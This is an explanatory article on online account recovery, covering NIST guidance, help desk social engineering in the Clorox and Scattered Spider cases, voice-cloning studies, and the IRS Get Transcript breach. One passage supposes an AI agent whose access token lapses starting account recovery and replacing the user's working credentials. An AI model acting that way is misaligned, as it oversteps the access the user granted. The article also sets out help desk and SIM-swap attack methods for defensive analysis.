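# Account recovery when AI agents act for users

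## How accounts are recovered and where AI agents come in

Account recovery is how a person regains control of an online account after losing the means of logging in, for example by forgetting a password or by losing or breaking a phone or security key. Nearly every service with a login has a recovery process. That process is also a second way into the account, and the service has to open it to someone who cannot log in at that moment. AI software can now imitate a voice or a face, which some recovery checks rely on. Services have also begun to let AI systems answer their customers, and customers have begun to let AI agents act for them.

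### Logging in, proving who you are, getting back in

An ordinary login is a form of authentication, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* defines as proving possession and control of an authenticator tied to the account. An authenticator is what a user logs in with, such as a password, a phone app or a passkey. A passkey is a cryptographic key that is stored on the user's device, or synced between devices, and works for only one site. A successful login shows that whoever is logging in controls the right authenticator, but not who they are, so even a pseudonymous forum account can have a very secure login.

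Identity proofing links a claim to a real person. The service collects information about someone, usually an identity document and a photo of their face, then checks that the document is real and that the face matches it. Banks do this when they open an account, but most forums never do.

Account recovery is the process of regaining access to an account after losing the authenticators needed to log in. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, define it narrowly. Under these guidelines, a user who has forgotten a password but can still log in another way is only adding a new authenticator, not recovering the account. In everyday usage, account recovery also includes any use of a "forgot password" link.

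Recovery is harder than the other acts because the usual evidence is missing. In *Is there a way out of this Amazon account recovery black hole?*, Elliott (2026) described Henry Dickson, a customer of more than 20 years, whose iPad failed during an update. When Dickson restored it, reinstalled the Amazon app and tried to log in, Amazon sent an approval request to the app on that same iPad, where Dickson could not see it without logging in. Amazon also had a page for uploading a driver's licence, but it required a login too, so it could not help anyone who was locked out. Dickson spoke to a dozen representatives over several days and mostly got the same link again. Dickson regained access only after writing to an executive and after Elliott, a consumer advocate, pressed the company. This is largely the customer's side of the story, and Amazon did call the account "compromised", which would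 give it some reason to resist restoring access.

The strictness is sensible because NIST tells services to presume that a thief holds any lost authenticator. An owner who has lost a phone and any stranger who has it may tell the service the same story. *Lost & Found* (Rao and Sonkeri, 2025), a security audit presented at the Black Hat conference, concludes that a service cannot verify whether a recovery request is genuine. The service also cannot keep strangers from making requests, since nobody asking has logged in. It has to rely on other evidence, most of which must be in place before the loss.

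An identity document can sometimes serve as a substitute, but only if the service has already established who opened the account. Otherwise, a passport can't show that its holder owns the account, because the service has no identity on record to match it against. NIST therefore rules out document checks for recovering accounts whose owners were never identified.

End-to-end encrypted services by design cannot read their users' data, so they may be unable to return it in readable form even when they are certain of a user's identity. *SoK* (2025), a survey of login and recovery on the web, notes that users of these services are responsible for maintaining their own access and often store the decryption keys themselves. It predicts that the risk of accidental loss will spread, because password managers, where many people now keep their passkeys, encrypt data in the same way.

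### The routes back in

NIST recognises four classes of recovery method and requires a service to support at least one of them.

- A saved recovery code is a long random string that the service gives the user at sign-up, to print or write down and keep offline.
- An issued recovery code is a shorter one that the service sends, when the user asks for recovery, to a postal address, email address or phone number on file.
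- A recovery contact is a trusted person whom the user has named in advance, and who receives such a code and passes it on.
- Repeated identity proofing takes the user again through some of the document and face checks that the service made when it first established who the user was.

Many services also have a help desk, where a worker runs the checks the service prescribes and resets the caller's login. NIST allows such extra methods if the service bases them on a risk analysis and documents them. NIST's list does not include questions about a mother's maiden name or a previous address, though services have long used them.

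These routes are alternatives, so the account is about as weak as the weakest one. Recovery must therefore be at least as secure as the normal login, as Saxe (2021) states in *Account Recovery (v3)*, a reference article for identity professionals. Saxe describes an online portal that broke this rule. The family held shares through it, and each year Saxe needed the tax forms and could not remember the password. Recovery required only the maiden name of Saxe's mother-in-law and the birth date of Saxe's wife. The portal then let Saxe in without requiring a new password or notifying the account holder. Many relatives could have supplied those two facts, which in effect served as the password.

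As an invented example of the rule, suppose a bank's passkeys stop every impostor at login but play no part in account recovery. Customers can recover an account with a saved code, a code sent by text message or a call to the help desk, and impostors succeed at these 0.01%, 1% and 5% of the time. An impostor who knows which method is weakest calls the help desk and has a 5% chance of getting in. One who tries all three has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.9999 × 0.99 × 0.95), assuming the attempts are independent.

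The total is between 5% and 6.01% whether or not the three chances are independent. Making the saved code ten times stronger would not noticeably change it, but closing the help desk route would reduce it to about 1%.

If the bank requires both the text message and the phone call, an impostor would pass both 0.05% of the time, assuming the two are independent. The figure could be as high as 1% if whoever can intercept the text also tends to have the answers the help desk asks for.

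Recovery does seem to be less secure than login on real services. Rao and Sonkeri tested 22 popular websites and found at least one weakness in recovery at every one. Their sample left out the 13 highest-ranked sites and any service that requires a real-life identity, so it is weak evidence about banks. They also define weakness broadly, counting everything from flaws that could let an impostor take over an account to the lack of an activity log. They attribute the gap to logins having moved from passwords to fingerprints and passkeys while recovery still relies on email and text messages, which lets an attacker bypass the stronger login.

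### What strictness costs

Closing the invented bank's help desk would also lock out every customer who had lost both the phone and the saved code. In *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, Büttner and Gruschka argue that authentication and recovery settings for everyday services have to keep an adversary out without locking out the real user, and that either failure can be severe.

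Saxe describes the choice as an "iron triangle", an idea from project management, with privacy, security and access continuity at its corners. Access continuity means the owner can keep using the account, or get back to it, when something goes wrong. Moving toward one corner means moving away from another, and positions in the triangle are relative. Ease of use is not a corner, though an easy recovery process usually sits close to access continuity.

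The share portal favoured access continuity and gave up nearly everything else. Saxe's bank combines security with access continuity but gives up privacy. Its online login is strict, but a customer can regain access at a branch with a driver's licence because the bank already knows who its customers are. Reddit asks for much less personal information and supports strong login with backup codes, but a user who loses the password, the second device and the codes permanently loses the account. Saxe does not rank these approaches and thinks each could be right, depending on the threats a service faces.

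The branch matters a lot in the bank's case. Saxe grants that people can deceive a clerk with a forged licence, but it is hard to do in bulk. Online, an impostor with a 5% chance per account could try 10,000 accounts and expect to open 500. A service without branches has to get the same assurance of identity through a screen or a phone line, where synthetic media (voice, images or video that AI has generated or altered) can do the most harm.

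### The service's AI and the user's AI

A support assistant is an AI system that a service runs to answer its customers. Some only explain where the recovery page is. Others can change accounts, so a single fault can expose many accounts at once. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) describes one such fault, an email check that failed during password resets.

A user's agent is an AI system that acts for the account holder. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the law and economics of such agents, calls them account-level proxies that, once authorised by a user, can read information, fill in forms, draft messages and carry out multi-step tasks inside the user's account. On this view, the agent acts within the account holder's permission and gains no separate right of access.

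Services often cannot see that permission. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, South (2025) warns that agents' actions are often indistinguishable from their users'. Agents that operate a web browser directly also bypass the controls that services place on software connections. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. Shrivastav, citing Axios in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*, added that the banks were struggling to tell agents from people and to determine whether the customers had consented.

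Software may now send a recovery request, and software may answer it, with different risks on each side. A support assistant that can reset logins can do so for every account it serves. A user's agent has only the access one user gave it, but the service may be unable to tell what that access is, or whether the user gave it any.

### Three reasons an agent may find the door shut

Sometimes only the agent's own permission has lapsed. An agent often works with an access token, a credential that lets a program act for a user for a limited time, and South points out that a long task can outlive it. The user still has the password and the phone, so there is nothing to recover. The user can log in and approve the agent again, or the service can renew the token under rules it set beforehand. If the token expires while the user is asleep, the agent can wait. If the agent treated the lapse as a lockout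 and started account recovery, it would replace the user's working credentials to fix a problem with its own token.

Recovery is harder when the user really is locked out and wants the agent's help. Much of Dickson's ordeal was clerical: finding the right page, repeating the story, and keeping a record of who had promised what. An agent could do a good deal of that work, but showing that the request comes from the account's owner is a separate problem. *Delegation Rights* frames the policy question as whether a user who can perform an action by hand may delegate it to a machine. A locked-out user currently can't do anything in the account by hand, so even a broad right to delegate would give the agent no access. The service is also still trying to establish whether the person behind the agent is the account holder.

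The agent may still have a working access token from before the lockout. NIST forbids services to treat a token alone as a sign that the user is present, because it can stay valid long after the user has left. An agent running on a stolen phone would look the same to the service as one running on a device the owner still has.

The third case is a user who cannot act at all because of illness, incapacity or death. *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026), also written for the OpenID Foundation, compares this case with power of attorney, by which one person gives another authority to act. Most online systems have no equivalent because they do not distinguish a person from that person's credentials. Families share passwords instead, and whoever has the password acts as the user. This is impersonation, even when well meant. The paper cites a dead US congressman whose social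 media account promoted a candidate for the vacant seat. It calls for delegation, in which the helper acts under a separate identity, within limits, and the service can trace and withdraw the authority. Apple's legacy contacts already work in a similar way. A user names people to receive access after death, and each gets a separate credential that opens some of the user's data but not the stored passwords.

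An AI agent can keep working after a stroke has left its user unable to confirm or withdraw its permission. Before giving a stand-in access, rather than returning the account to its owner, the service has to decide whether the owner truly cannot act and whether the owner chose that stand-in. Flanagan and colleagues found no defined protocol for telling a service that an account holder has died or become incapacitated.

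## Help desk calls and cloned voices

Most recovery routes run on software, but in a help desk call a person has to decide, usually while the caller waits, whether the voice belongs to the account's owner.

### What happens on the call

An employee who cannot log in phones the help desk, gives a name, and says that the password has stopped working or that the phone with the login app is gone. The help desk worker has to confirm that the caller is that employee, and then resets whatever is needed, often only the password. If the phone is gone too, the worker also resets the second factor, the extra proof required after the password, such as a code or an approval on a phone. A caller who gets a new password and the right to enrol a new phone has everything needed to log in.

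A lawsuit made public the written rules for such calls at Clorox, a US maker of bleach and other household products. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), the help desk worker first had to send the caller to MyID, a tool employees used to verify themselves and reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the worker had to ask for the caller's MyID username and the name of the caller's manager. After the reset, the worker had to send confirmation emails to the employee and the manager.

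MyID's main virtue is that it takes the decision away from the help desk worker. The fallback is much weaker because many colleagues could know a manager's name, and other questions about personal facts have the same flaw. The emails don't prevent anything by themselves, but they give the real employee or the manager a chance to object if one of them reads the message before the impostor has done much.

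The worker has little information for telling an impostor from a genuine caller, which helps the impostor. Someone who has lost a phone has no working second factor, may have no access to the company network, and is probably in a hurry, so the worker learns very little when a caller can't produce evidence. The consequences for the worker are also lopsided. Refusing a genuine caller leaves a colleague annoyed and unable to work, and the worker hears about it at once, while helping an impostor looks like a successful call.

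*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of telephone scams in which people under time pressure relied on shortcuts instead of checking systematically, and in which people went along with scam callers despite voicing suspicion. Those studies looked at the targets of scams rather than at help desk staff, who have a procedure to follow, though it only helps if they use it.

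### The Clorox calls

Cognizant, a large IT services company, had run Clorox's help desk since 2013. In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court over calls the desk took on 11 August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives a detailed account based on the complaint, which includes partial transcripts of the calls, so it presents Clorox's version of events.

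A caller posing as an employee asked a help desk worker for a new password for Okta, a service staff use to log in to their work applications. The worker told the caller to connect to the company's private network. "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," the caller answered, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. The worker offered to provide one and reset both the network and Okta passwords. The caller then said the Microsoft second factor wasn't working, and the worker reset that too.

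The caller rang back twice that day. The desk reset the Microsoft factor and the Okta credentials a second time, and also changed the phone number that received the account's text message codes. Clorox says that nobody ever verified the caller's identity or sent the emails to the employee and the manager.

The intruder used that account to gather information about the network, then targeted another employee, who worked in IT security and whose account had privileged access. In two more calls, the intruder got the help desk to reset that employee's second factors. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but it still had to take almost all its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Sales volume fell 6% over the next six months. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs, with most of the rest from lost business. It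 has also reported $100 million in insurance recoveries.

Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow scope of help desk work, which it "reasonably performed", and that it had never managed Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's internal security system "inept". Maxie Reynolds, a specialist in social engineering (manipulating people into granting access) who was not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement would require the full transcripts. Reynolds added that if the caller only had to ask, the failure was negligence, not social engineering.

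According to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*, the suit claimed that Cognizant broke its contract, failed in its duty to treat Clorox fairly and honestly under it, was grossly negligent, and intentionally misrepresented facts. In March 2026 the judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit proceed, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The ruling does not establish that Clorox's account is true.

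For the design of a recovery process, the fact that a worker could apparently skip every check and still complete the reset matters more than which company was at fault. Clorox had updated its rules in January 2023 and held weekly meetings about them with the desk's managers. According to Clorox, Cognizant repeatedly gave assurances that its staff were following the rules. But a written rule works only if staff follow it on every call, and an impostor can keep calling until someone doesn't.

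As an invented example, suppose workers follow the procedure on 99% of calls, and following it always stops an impostor. An impostor who calls once then has a 1% chance of getting through. If lapses are independent, the chance rises to about 10% over ten calls (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 39% over fifty. Better training might raise the 99% a little. A reset tool that stays locked until the check succeeds would prevent most of these lapses, and would also let the company count failed attempts on an account and block further ones.

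### The complaint against a Scattered Spider suspect

Press reports linked the Clorox attack to Scattered Spider, a hacking group that specialises in tricking help desks, although SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* noted that the link was unconfirmed. In September 2025 US prosecutors unsealed a complaint against Thalha Jubair, a 19-year-old Londoner whom they accuse of belonging to the group. According to the Justice Department's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*, Jubair and others carried out at least 120 network intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025 and extorted 47 US entities, and victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms.

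Gerut (2025), in *London teenager orchestrated 'help desk' extortion scheme against 47 U.S. companies*, reported that two financial firms paid $25 million and $36.2 million, together more than half the total paid. The average per victim is therefore a poor guide to a typical case.

The department's announcement describes the method only as social engineering. In nearly all the attacks, according to The Record's *DOJ*, which draws on the complaint, the attackers called the help desk, asked for a password reset, took over an administrator's account, and then stole and encrypted data.

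One of the alleged targets was the US federal court system. Prosecutors say that on 8 January 2025 Jubair persuaded a worker at the courts' help desk to reset someone else's password, and that the intruders then took over other accounts, including a federal magistrate judge's. They searched the judge's email for "subpoena" and for the name of their own group, and used a court account to ask a financial company for an emergency disclosure of customer data. One bad reset can therefore affect organisations that had no part in the call, because they trust the compromised account.

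These are allegations. In July 2026 a British court jailed Jubair for five and a half years, but for a separate attack on Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

### Did the callers need a cloned voice?

The callers in these cases do not seem to have needed cloned voices. Clorox does not claim that its caller used one, and its lawyers wrote that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy or sophisticated hacking techniques". The Justice Department does not mention cloned voices either. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, found a court transcript in which a judge told lawyers that a hacker had obtained a reset by impersonating a judge over the phone. That account also mentions only a phone call.

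This makes sense because a contractor's employee who serves a company with thousands of staff has probably never heard the person the caller claims to be, so any plausible voice is enough. Cloning that person's voice helps only if the listener knows it or a machine compares the caller's voice with a stored recording.

Some voice fraud outside account recovery depends on convincing the listener that the caller is a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) cites a UK energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 after a caller used AI to imitate the chief executive of its parent company.

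Synthetic speech that imitates nobody may matter more for help desks than cloned voices, because it makes calls cheap. Bhatti and colleagues cite experiments in which an automated calling system, built from a language model and synthetic speech, got sensitive information out of people at substantial rates. If a fifty-call campaign costs little more than one call, the relevant figure is the 39% in the invented example above, and that risk does not depend on how well anyone can recognise a voice.

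### What listeners can tell

A worker trying to catch a synthetic caller by ear has two separate tasks, recognising the speaker and noticing that a machine is speaking, and people do badly at both.

A survey by Sun and colleagues describes a 2025 study in which Barrington and colleagues cloned voices with a commercial system and played them to listeners. The listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person around 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common answers. In an earlier experiment in English and Mandarin, which the survey also covers, listeners spotted deepfakes about 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

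Tang and Groh ran a much larger test of the first task. For Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, 1,290 listeners gave 124,876 judgements on pairs of recordings of 100 public figures, deciding each time whether both came from one person. The comparison with real recordings is what makes the results useful:

| What listeners heard beside a real recording of a speaker | Share of "same person" answers |
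|---|---|
| Another real recording of that speaker | 69% |
| A clone of that speaker | 59% |
| A real recording of a different speaker of the same gender, age group and broad accent group | 26% |

The real voice was judged to be the same person 69% of the time, and the clones 59%. A help desk that relied on this judgement would turn away nearly a third of genuine owners and admit most clones. A "same person" verdict multiplies the odds that the caller is the owner rather than a clone by only about 1.2 (0.69 ÷ 0.59). For an ordinary human impostor, the figure is about 2.7 (0.69 ÷ 0.26).

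A help desk worker's task would be harder in one respect, because these listeners heard the two recordings seconds apart and a worker normally has nothing to compare the caller with. The clones' 59% is well below the 80% in the earlier study, but this does not show that clones are getting worse, because the two studies used different speakers and designs. A proper comparison would also need the earlier study's figure for real recordings, which the survey does not give.

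Of the studies on whether people recognize an AI voice, the one by Bhatti and colleagues most closely resembles a scam call. They wrote four short scripts, covering bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Two human speakers and two commercial AI voices delivered the scripts, each once calmly and once urgently, for 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two US participants labelled each clip as human, AI or unsure. On average they got 6 of 16 right, or 37.5%.

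Bhatti and colleagues call this below chance, which overstates how poorly listeners did. They counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so someone who picked at random among the three options would have scored about 33%, not 50%. Their other measure is more convincing. It compares how readily listeners called AI clips and human clips "AI", and the difference was close to zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. The sample is small, and the AI voices were stock voices rather than clones, so the study measures whether people notice synthetic speech, not whether they would recognise a particular person.

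The reasons listeners gave explain much of the failure. They took pauses, "um" and small stumbles as signs of a human, but the researchers had scripted the same stumbles for both kinds of voice. They also found some clear human recordings too smooth. Listeners were often quite confident when wrong, and those who had taken cybersecurity awareness courses still misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips.

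Even perfect detection of synthetic speech would not show whether a caller is authorized to recover an account. The Clorox caller may well have been a person speaking in an ordinary voice, and an AI caller may have the customer's permission to call.

### Why voiceprints and detectors do not settle it

Some banks and other services use software to check callers' voices. The software turns a recorded sample of the customer's voice into a numerical template, often called a voiceprint, and scores how closely the voice on later calls matches it. The result doesn't depend on a worker who may be tired or eager to help, and good systems are accurate on real recordings. The four best supervised models that Tang and Groh tested had error rates below 2% at telling real speakers apart.

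That accuracy does not carry over to clones. Developers train these systems on recordings labelled by who spoke, so the systems learn to give a high score to any voice that closely resembles the customer's recordings, as a clone is made to do. Tang and Groh argue that a bank's system trained this way would likely accept clones as the customer, including some that a human listener would hear as someone else. They infer this from how such systems learn and did not test a bank's system. They propose training models on listeners' judgements. That would catch the clones that sound wrong to people, but most clones in their data did not sound wrong to most listeners.

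A more basic objection is that voices may not identify people the way fingerprints do. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence going back to the 1940s and finds no support for the belief that each person has a stable and unique vocal imprint. People produce each utterance afresh, and how they sound varies with emotion, health, age, microphone and telephone line. Systems that do very well in tests under matched conditions can do much worse when conditions differ.

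Yang and colleagues' history of the term includes a cautionary example from 1962, when Lawrence Kersta reported identifying speakers correctly 99.65% of the time by comparing pictures of their speech. His experiments were closed-set, meaning that the right speaker was always among the candidates. A help desk caller, by contrast, may be someone the company has never recorded. Yang and colleagues argue that voices do carry information about who is speaking, but that it is probabilistic, and that a claim about identity should go no further than the conditions in which the system has been tested.

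Voice checks also pose a practical problem for account recovery because modern systems can clone a voice from a short recording, and customers cannot replace their voice as they would a stolen password.

Detectors instead look for traces of synthesis in the sound. Sun and colleagues note that voice generators tend to smooth away individual detail and may handle rare words or regional pronunciation inconsistently, which detectors can exploit. But their survey also finds that detecting synthetic voices lags behind detecting synthetic images and video. In one large comparison, people and detectors tended to fail on the same kinds of fake. In another, detectors wrongly flagged genuine human speech more often than people did.

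Because most callers are genuine, even an accurate detector can flag far more honest callers than clones. In another invented example, 100 of every 100,000 recovery calls use a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of the rest. It flags 95 clones and 2,997 honest callers, so about 1 flagged call in 33 is a clone. An alarm could still be a reason to ask for stronger evidence, but refusing every flagged call would shut out thousands of honest people. The absence of an alarm would not rule out a human impostor.

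### Checks that do not rely on the voice

The remaining option is to test something the caller can't supply by talking. The best such test reaches the account's owner through an independent channel, one that the person asking for recovery can't read or operate.

In a call-back, the worker ends the call and dials the number already on file for the employee. This stops even an impostor with a good story and a perfect voice clone, because the real employee answers the phone. The check works only if the stored number is right. At Clorox, the desk changed the number on the account at the caller's request, so any later call to the new number would have reached the impostor. A call-back therefore has to use a number that was on file before the current trouble began, and changing that number needs at least as strong a check as the reset.

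Attackers can also take over a victim's phone number through a SIM swap, which moves the number to a device they control. That device then receives the victim's calls and text messages. KrebsOnSecurity describes a group that sold SIM swaps, and an account allegedly belonging to Jubair that offered to forward AT&T customers' calls for up to $1,200 a line. KrebsOnSecurity also calculated that three SIM-swapping groups had broken into T-Mobile more than a hundred times in the last seven months of 2022, based on the groups' own notices.

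A price like that protects an account worth a few hundred dollars fairly well, but it is no obstacle to someone hoping for a ransom of $25 million. Honest users who have lost their phones also can't answer the call, and if a thief has the phone, the thief may pick up.

**Manager approval.** Clorox's fallback procedure required the manager's name before the reset and an email to the manager afterwards, but it did not require the manager's approval. To get approval, the help desk worker would contact the manager using details from the company directory, not from the caller, and wait for a yes before the reset. A lapse by the worker alone would then no longer be enough to let an attacker in.

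If the manager then phones the employee, or takes a call from them, and relies on recognising the voice, cloning becomes a far more serious threat than it was at the help desk, because the manager knows how the employee sounds. The relevant figure would then be the 80% of clones that passed for the real person in the study by Barrington and colleagues. A manager who walks over to the employee's desk has much better evidence, as does one who already knows that the employee broke a phone that morning.

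Approval also works badly at the top of an organisation. The hacker in the transcript that KrebsOnSecurity found was impersonating a judge, and it is not obvious whose approval a help desk worker should seek, or dare to insist on, when the caller claims to be a judge. Accounts with special powers, like that of the IT security employee at Clorox, probably need a second approver named in advance. Consumers have no manager to ask, so their nearest equivalent is a recovery contact.

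A help desk worker can check a caller without relying on their voice by sending a request to a phone or laptop that the employee registered earlier. The worker continues only if someone approves the request on that device. This is quick, and close to ideal for an employee who has forgotten a password but still has the phone.

Help desk workers can usually remove a device from an account, which is dangerous when the caller is an impostor. The Clorox help desk failed this way when the caller said the second factor was not working and the desk simply reset it. If workers may waive the prompt whenever a caller reports a broken phone, impostors will report broken phones. The waiver needs its own, stricter check, because the caller is asking the company to accept a new device in place of the old one.

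People can also approve the wrong thing. In 2022, according to KrebsOnSecurity, a phishing campaign directed employees at hundreds of companies to fake login pages, and the attackers used the passwords and one-time codes entered there to log in to the real sites. The campaign led to intrusions at more than 130 organisations. A help desk that asks a caller to read out a code is vulnerable in the same way if an impostor can get the account owner to pass it on. The owner is more likely to notice the fraud if the prompt states the request, for example that a caller is asking the help desk to replace the owner's phone.

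**Appearing in person.** After the 2024 cyberattack on Transport for London, all 27,000 of its employees had to go to one of its offices to reset their passwords, according to the UK's National Crime Agency. A cloned voice doesn't help an impostor who has to appear in person and risk arrest. Staff can also compare the visitor with the photo on file or ask a colleague to vouch for them.

If each visit took an hour of working time, 27,000 visits would take about 15 working years. At an assumed £30 an hour, that would cost £810,000, compared with the £29 million that the attack reportedly cost in losses and recovery. In ordinary times, only the few employees who had lost every other means of logging in would need to come. The check excludes people who work far from any office, unless the company arranges for someone trustworthy to see them locally. A video call is the obvious substitute, but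 it brings back the problem of synthetic media.

An employer can combine these checks because it knows its staff, has managers, and usually has a building. An online shop or email provider often has no equivalent for its customers. If a customer calls without the phone needed for a call-back or prompt, the help desk can rely only on what the caller says.

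## Knowledge questions

When services can't verify a caller through a phone number, a registered device or a manager, they have long fallen back on questions about the caller's own life. Many websites ask the same kind of question when a user clicks "forgot password", with no worker involved.

### Questions the user chose and questions from the files

At sign-up, the user picks a security question, such as "What was your first pet's name?", and types an answer, which the service stores. To recover the account, the user has to give the same answer.

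Record-based questions don't have to be set up in advance, so a service can ask them of someone it has never dealt with before. The service, or a credit agency working for it, draws the questions from the person's credit file or from public records. For example, it may ask which of four lenders holds their car loan. People in the industry call these "out-of-wallet" questions because a thief would not find the answers in a stolen wallet.

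In *Data Protection* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained that agencies use record-based questions because they assume only the true owner of an identity would know the answers. Security questions rest on the same assumption. Both kinds of question also assume that the owner can give the answer when asked.

### What Google measured in 2015

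*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) analysed hundreds of millions of stored answers and millions of recovery attempts from real Google accounts. Slides by Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues give a figure of about 11 million attempts, from 2013.

To measure guessing, they calculated how often an impostor who knew nothing about the account's owner would succeed by trying the most common answers first. Most of the figures below come from Bursztein and Caron (2015), a post on Google's security blog titled *New Research*. The frequent flyer figure comes from a 2016 summary with the same title as the paper.

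| Question | Users | Guesses allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | English-speaking | 1 | 19.7% |
| Frequent flyer number | English-speaking | 1 | 4.2% |
| Father's middle name | Spanish-speaking | 10 | 21% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic-speaking | 10 | nearly 24% |
| City of birth | Korean-speaking | 10 | 39% |
| Favourite food | Korean-speaking | 10 | 43% |

Nearly one in five English-speaking users gave "pizza" as their favorite food. Names and cities are also easy to guess where a few of them are very common. Frequent flyer numbers should be unique, but many users made one up and chose the same number as other people. Of the users who admitted to giving false answers, 37% said they wanted to make them harder to guess, but overall the false answers made guessing easier.

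Among English-speaking account owners in the US, 40% could not give their own answer when they needed it. The same users succeeded more than 80% of the time with a code sent by text message and nearly 75% of the time with one sent by email. Questions that were harder for impostors to guess were also harder for owners to answer. Owners gave their first phone number correctly 55% of the time, their library card number 22% of the time and their frequent flyer number 9% of the time. An impostor with a single guess at a frequent flyer number would succeed almost half as often as the owner.

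Asking two questions instead of one would stop more impostors but also more account owners. Google never did this, but Bursztein and Caron calculated the effect for the two questions that users remembered best. Owners recalled their city of birth 79% of the time and their father's middle name 74% of the time, but both only 59% of the time. With ten guesses, an impostor would get the city 6.9% of the time, the name 14.6% of the time and both 1% of the time.

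The combined figures are roughly the products of the separate ones, which is accurate only if the two answers are independent. That is a reasonable assumption for a stranger who is guessing, but not for a cousin or anyone with a leaked file on the owner, who probably knows both answers.

### The tax transcripts

A service can limit the number of attempts to hold off strangers who guess, but this doesn't stop impostors who already have the answers, as in the Get Transcript breach.

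In January 2014, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) launched Get Transcript, a web application that let taxpayers view and download their tax records. It posed the same problem as account recovery, since people had to prove who they were without an existing login. The agency's inspector general, TIGTA, described the process in *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals Potentially Affected* (2016). Users confirmed an email address, entered five pieces of personal information and then answered record-based questions. The email step did not help establish identity, because the IRS sent the confirmation code to whatever address the applicant typed in.

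In May 2015 the IRS noticed many undeliverable confirmation emails, and a week later it took the application offline. It initially identified 224,688 suspicious attempts. In 151,943 of them, the impostor entered the personal information correctly, and in 124,870 of those (82%), the impostor also passed the questions that only the taxpayer was supposed to be able to answer.

The count later grew to an estimated 724,000 accounts, according to TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016), which also reported that the fraudsters had used personal information stolen from third parties. The IRS linked about 252,400 potentially fraudulent tax returns to the incident. It stopped most of them, which had claimed $1.55 billion, but had already paid $490 million in refunds on the other 63,000. The IRS cautioned that some of the suspicious accesses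 might prove legitimate, for example where relatives had shared an email address.

The IRS's monitoring failed as well as its questions. In July 2014 one user tried to get through the process 902 times in 24 hours, and TIGTA found that the IRS was not monitoring its logs adequately. Better monitoring would have reduced the number of victims, but it would not have made a correct answer better evidence of a user's identity.

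The IRS also estimated that about 22% of legitimate taxpayers could not get through the same process. Even if every genuine taxpayer had answered the questions correctly, right answers would have multiplied the odds that the person was genuine by only about 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.82). Listeners' judgments of cloned voices in Tang and Groh's experiment were about as informative. If the 22% all failed on the questions, so that only 78% of genuine taxpayers passed them, right answers were slightly more typical of the thieves.

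### What NIST forbids

NIST dropped security questions first, in the 2017 edition of its guidelines. *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the answers are often "private but not secret", and that people reuse them on many sites. The answers are also hard to store safely. A service normally keeps passwords in a scrambled form that a thief cannot easily read, but this works only if the user types exactly the same thing each time. Someone who wrote "Central High" at sign-up may write "Central High School" three years later, so services often store the answers as readable text.

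NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) applied the ban to account recovery. A service may not reset a password based on stored questions and answers, because that would leave the account open to takeover. The 2017 edition still allowed services to use record-based questions to check weaker kinds of identity evidence, but not to meet the verification requirements of the two higher levels of identity proofing.

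The July 2025 edition removed that role. NIST now requires that "Knowledge-based verification (KBV) or knowledge-based authentication" methods "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification", the step that links a living person to the identity they claim. The ban applies at every level of identity proofing. It does not stop a service from asking for a name and date of birth to find the right record, because NIST's definition of knowledge-based verification excludes that.

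NIST left one exception: "CSPs MAY employ KBV as part of its fraud management program." A credential service provider (CSP) checks identities and registers people's authenticators. It may therefore treat an odd answer as a reason for suspicion, but may not accept a correct answer as proof of identity.

The guidelines are voluntary outside the US government, so a shop or an email provider can still ask users to name their first pet, though the guidelines advise against it.

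### Who still asks

Federal agencies were slow to stop using record-based questions. Of the six that GAO examined in 2019, only the IRS and the General Services Administration had dropped them. The agency that runs Medicare had no plans to, because it did not think the alternatives were feasible for the people it serves. GAO has since closed all its recommendations. It closed those for the Medicare agency, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs because they had drawn up plans to move away from the questions, so they may still be using them. The Postal Service had replaced the questions for one of its services.

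The IRS still requires knowledge questions when taxpayers remotely sign the forms authorising electronic filing, according to *Is Knowledge-Based Authentication Enough for Remote Signing?* by Verdocs, which sells electronic signature software. Verdocs cites an IRS publication revised in December 2025.

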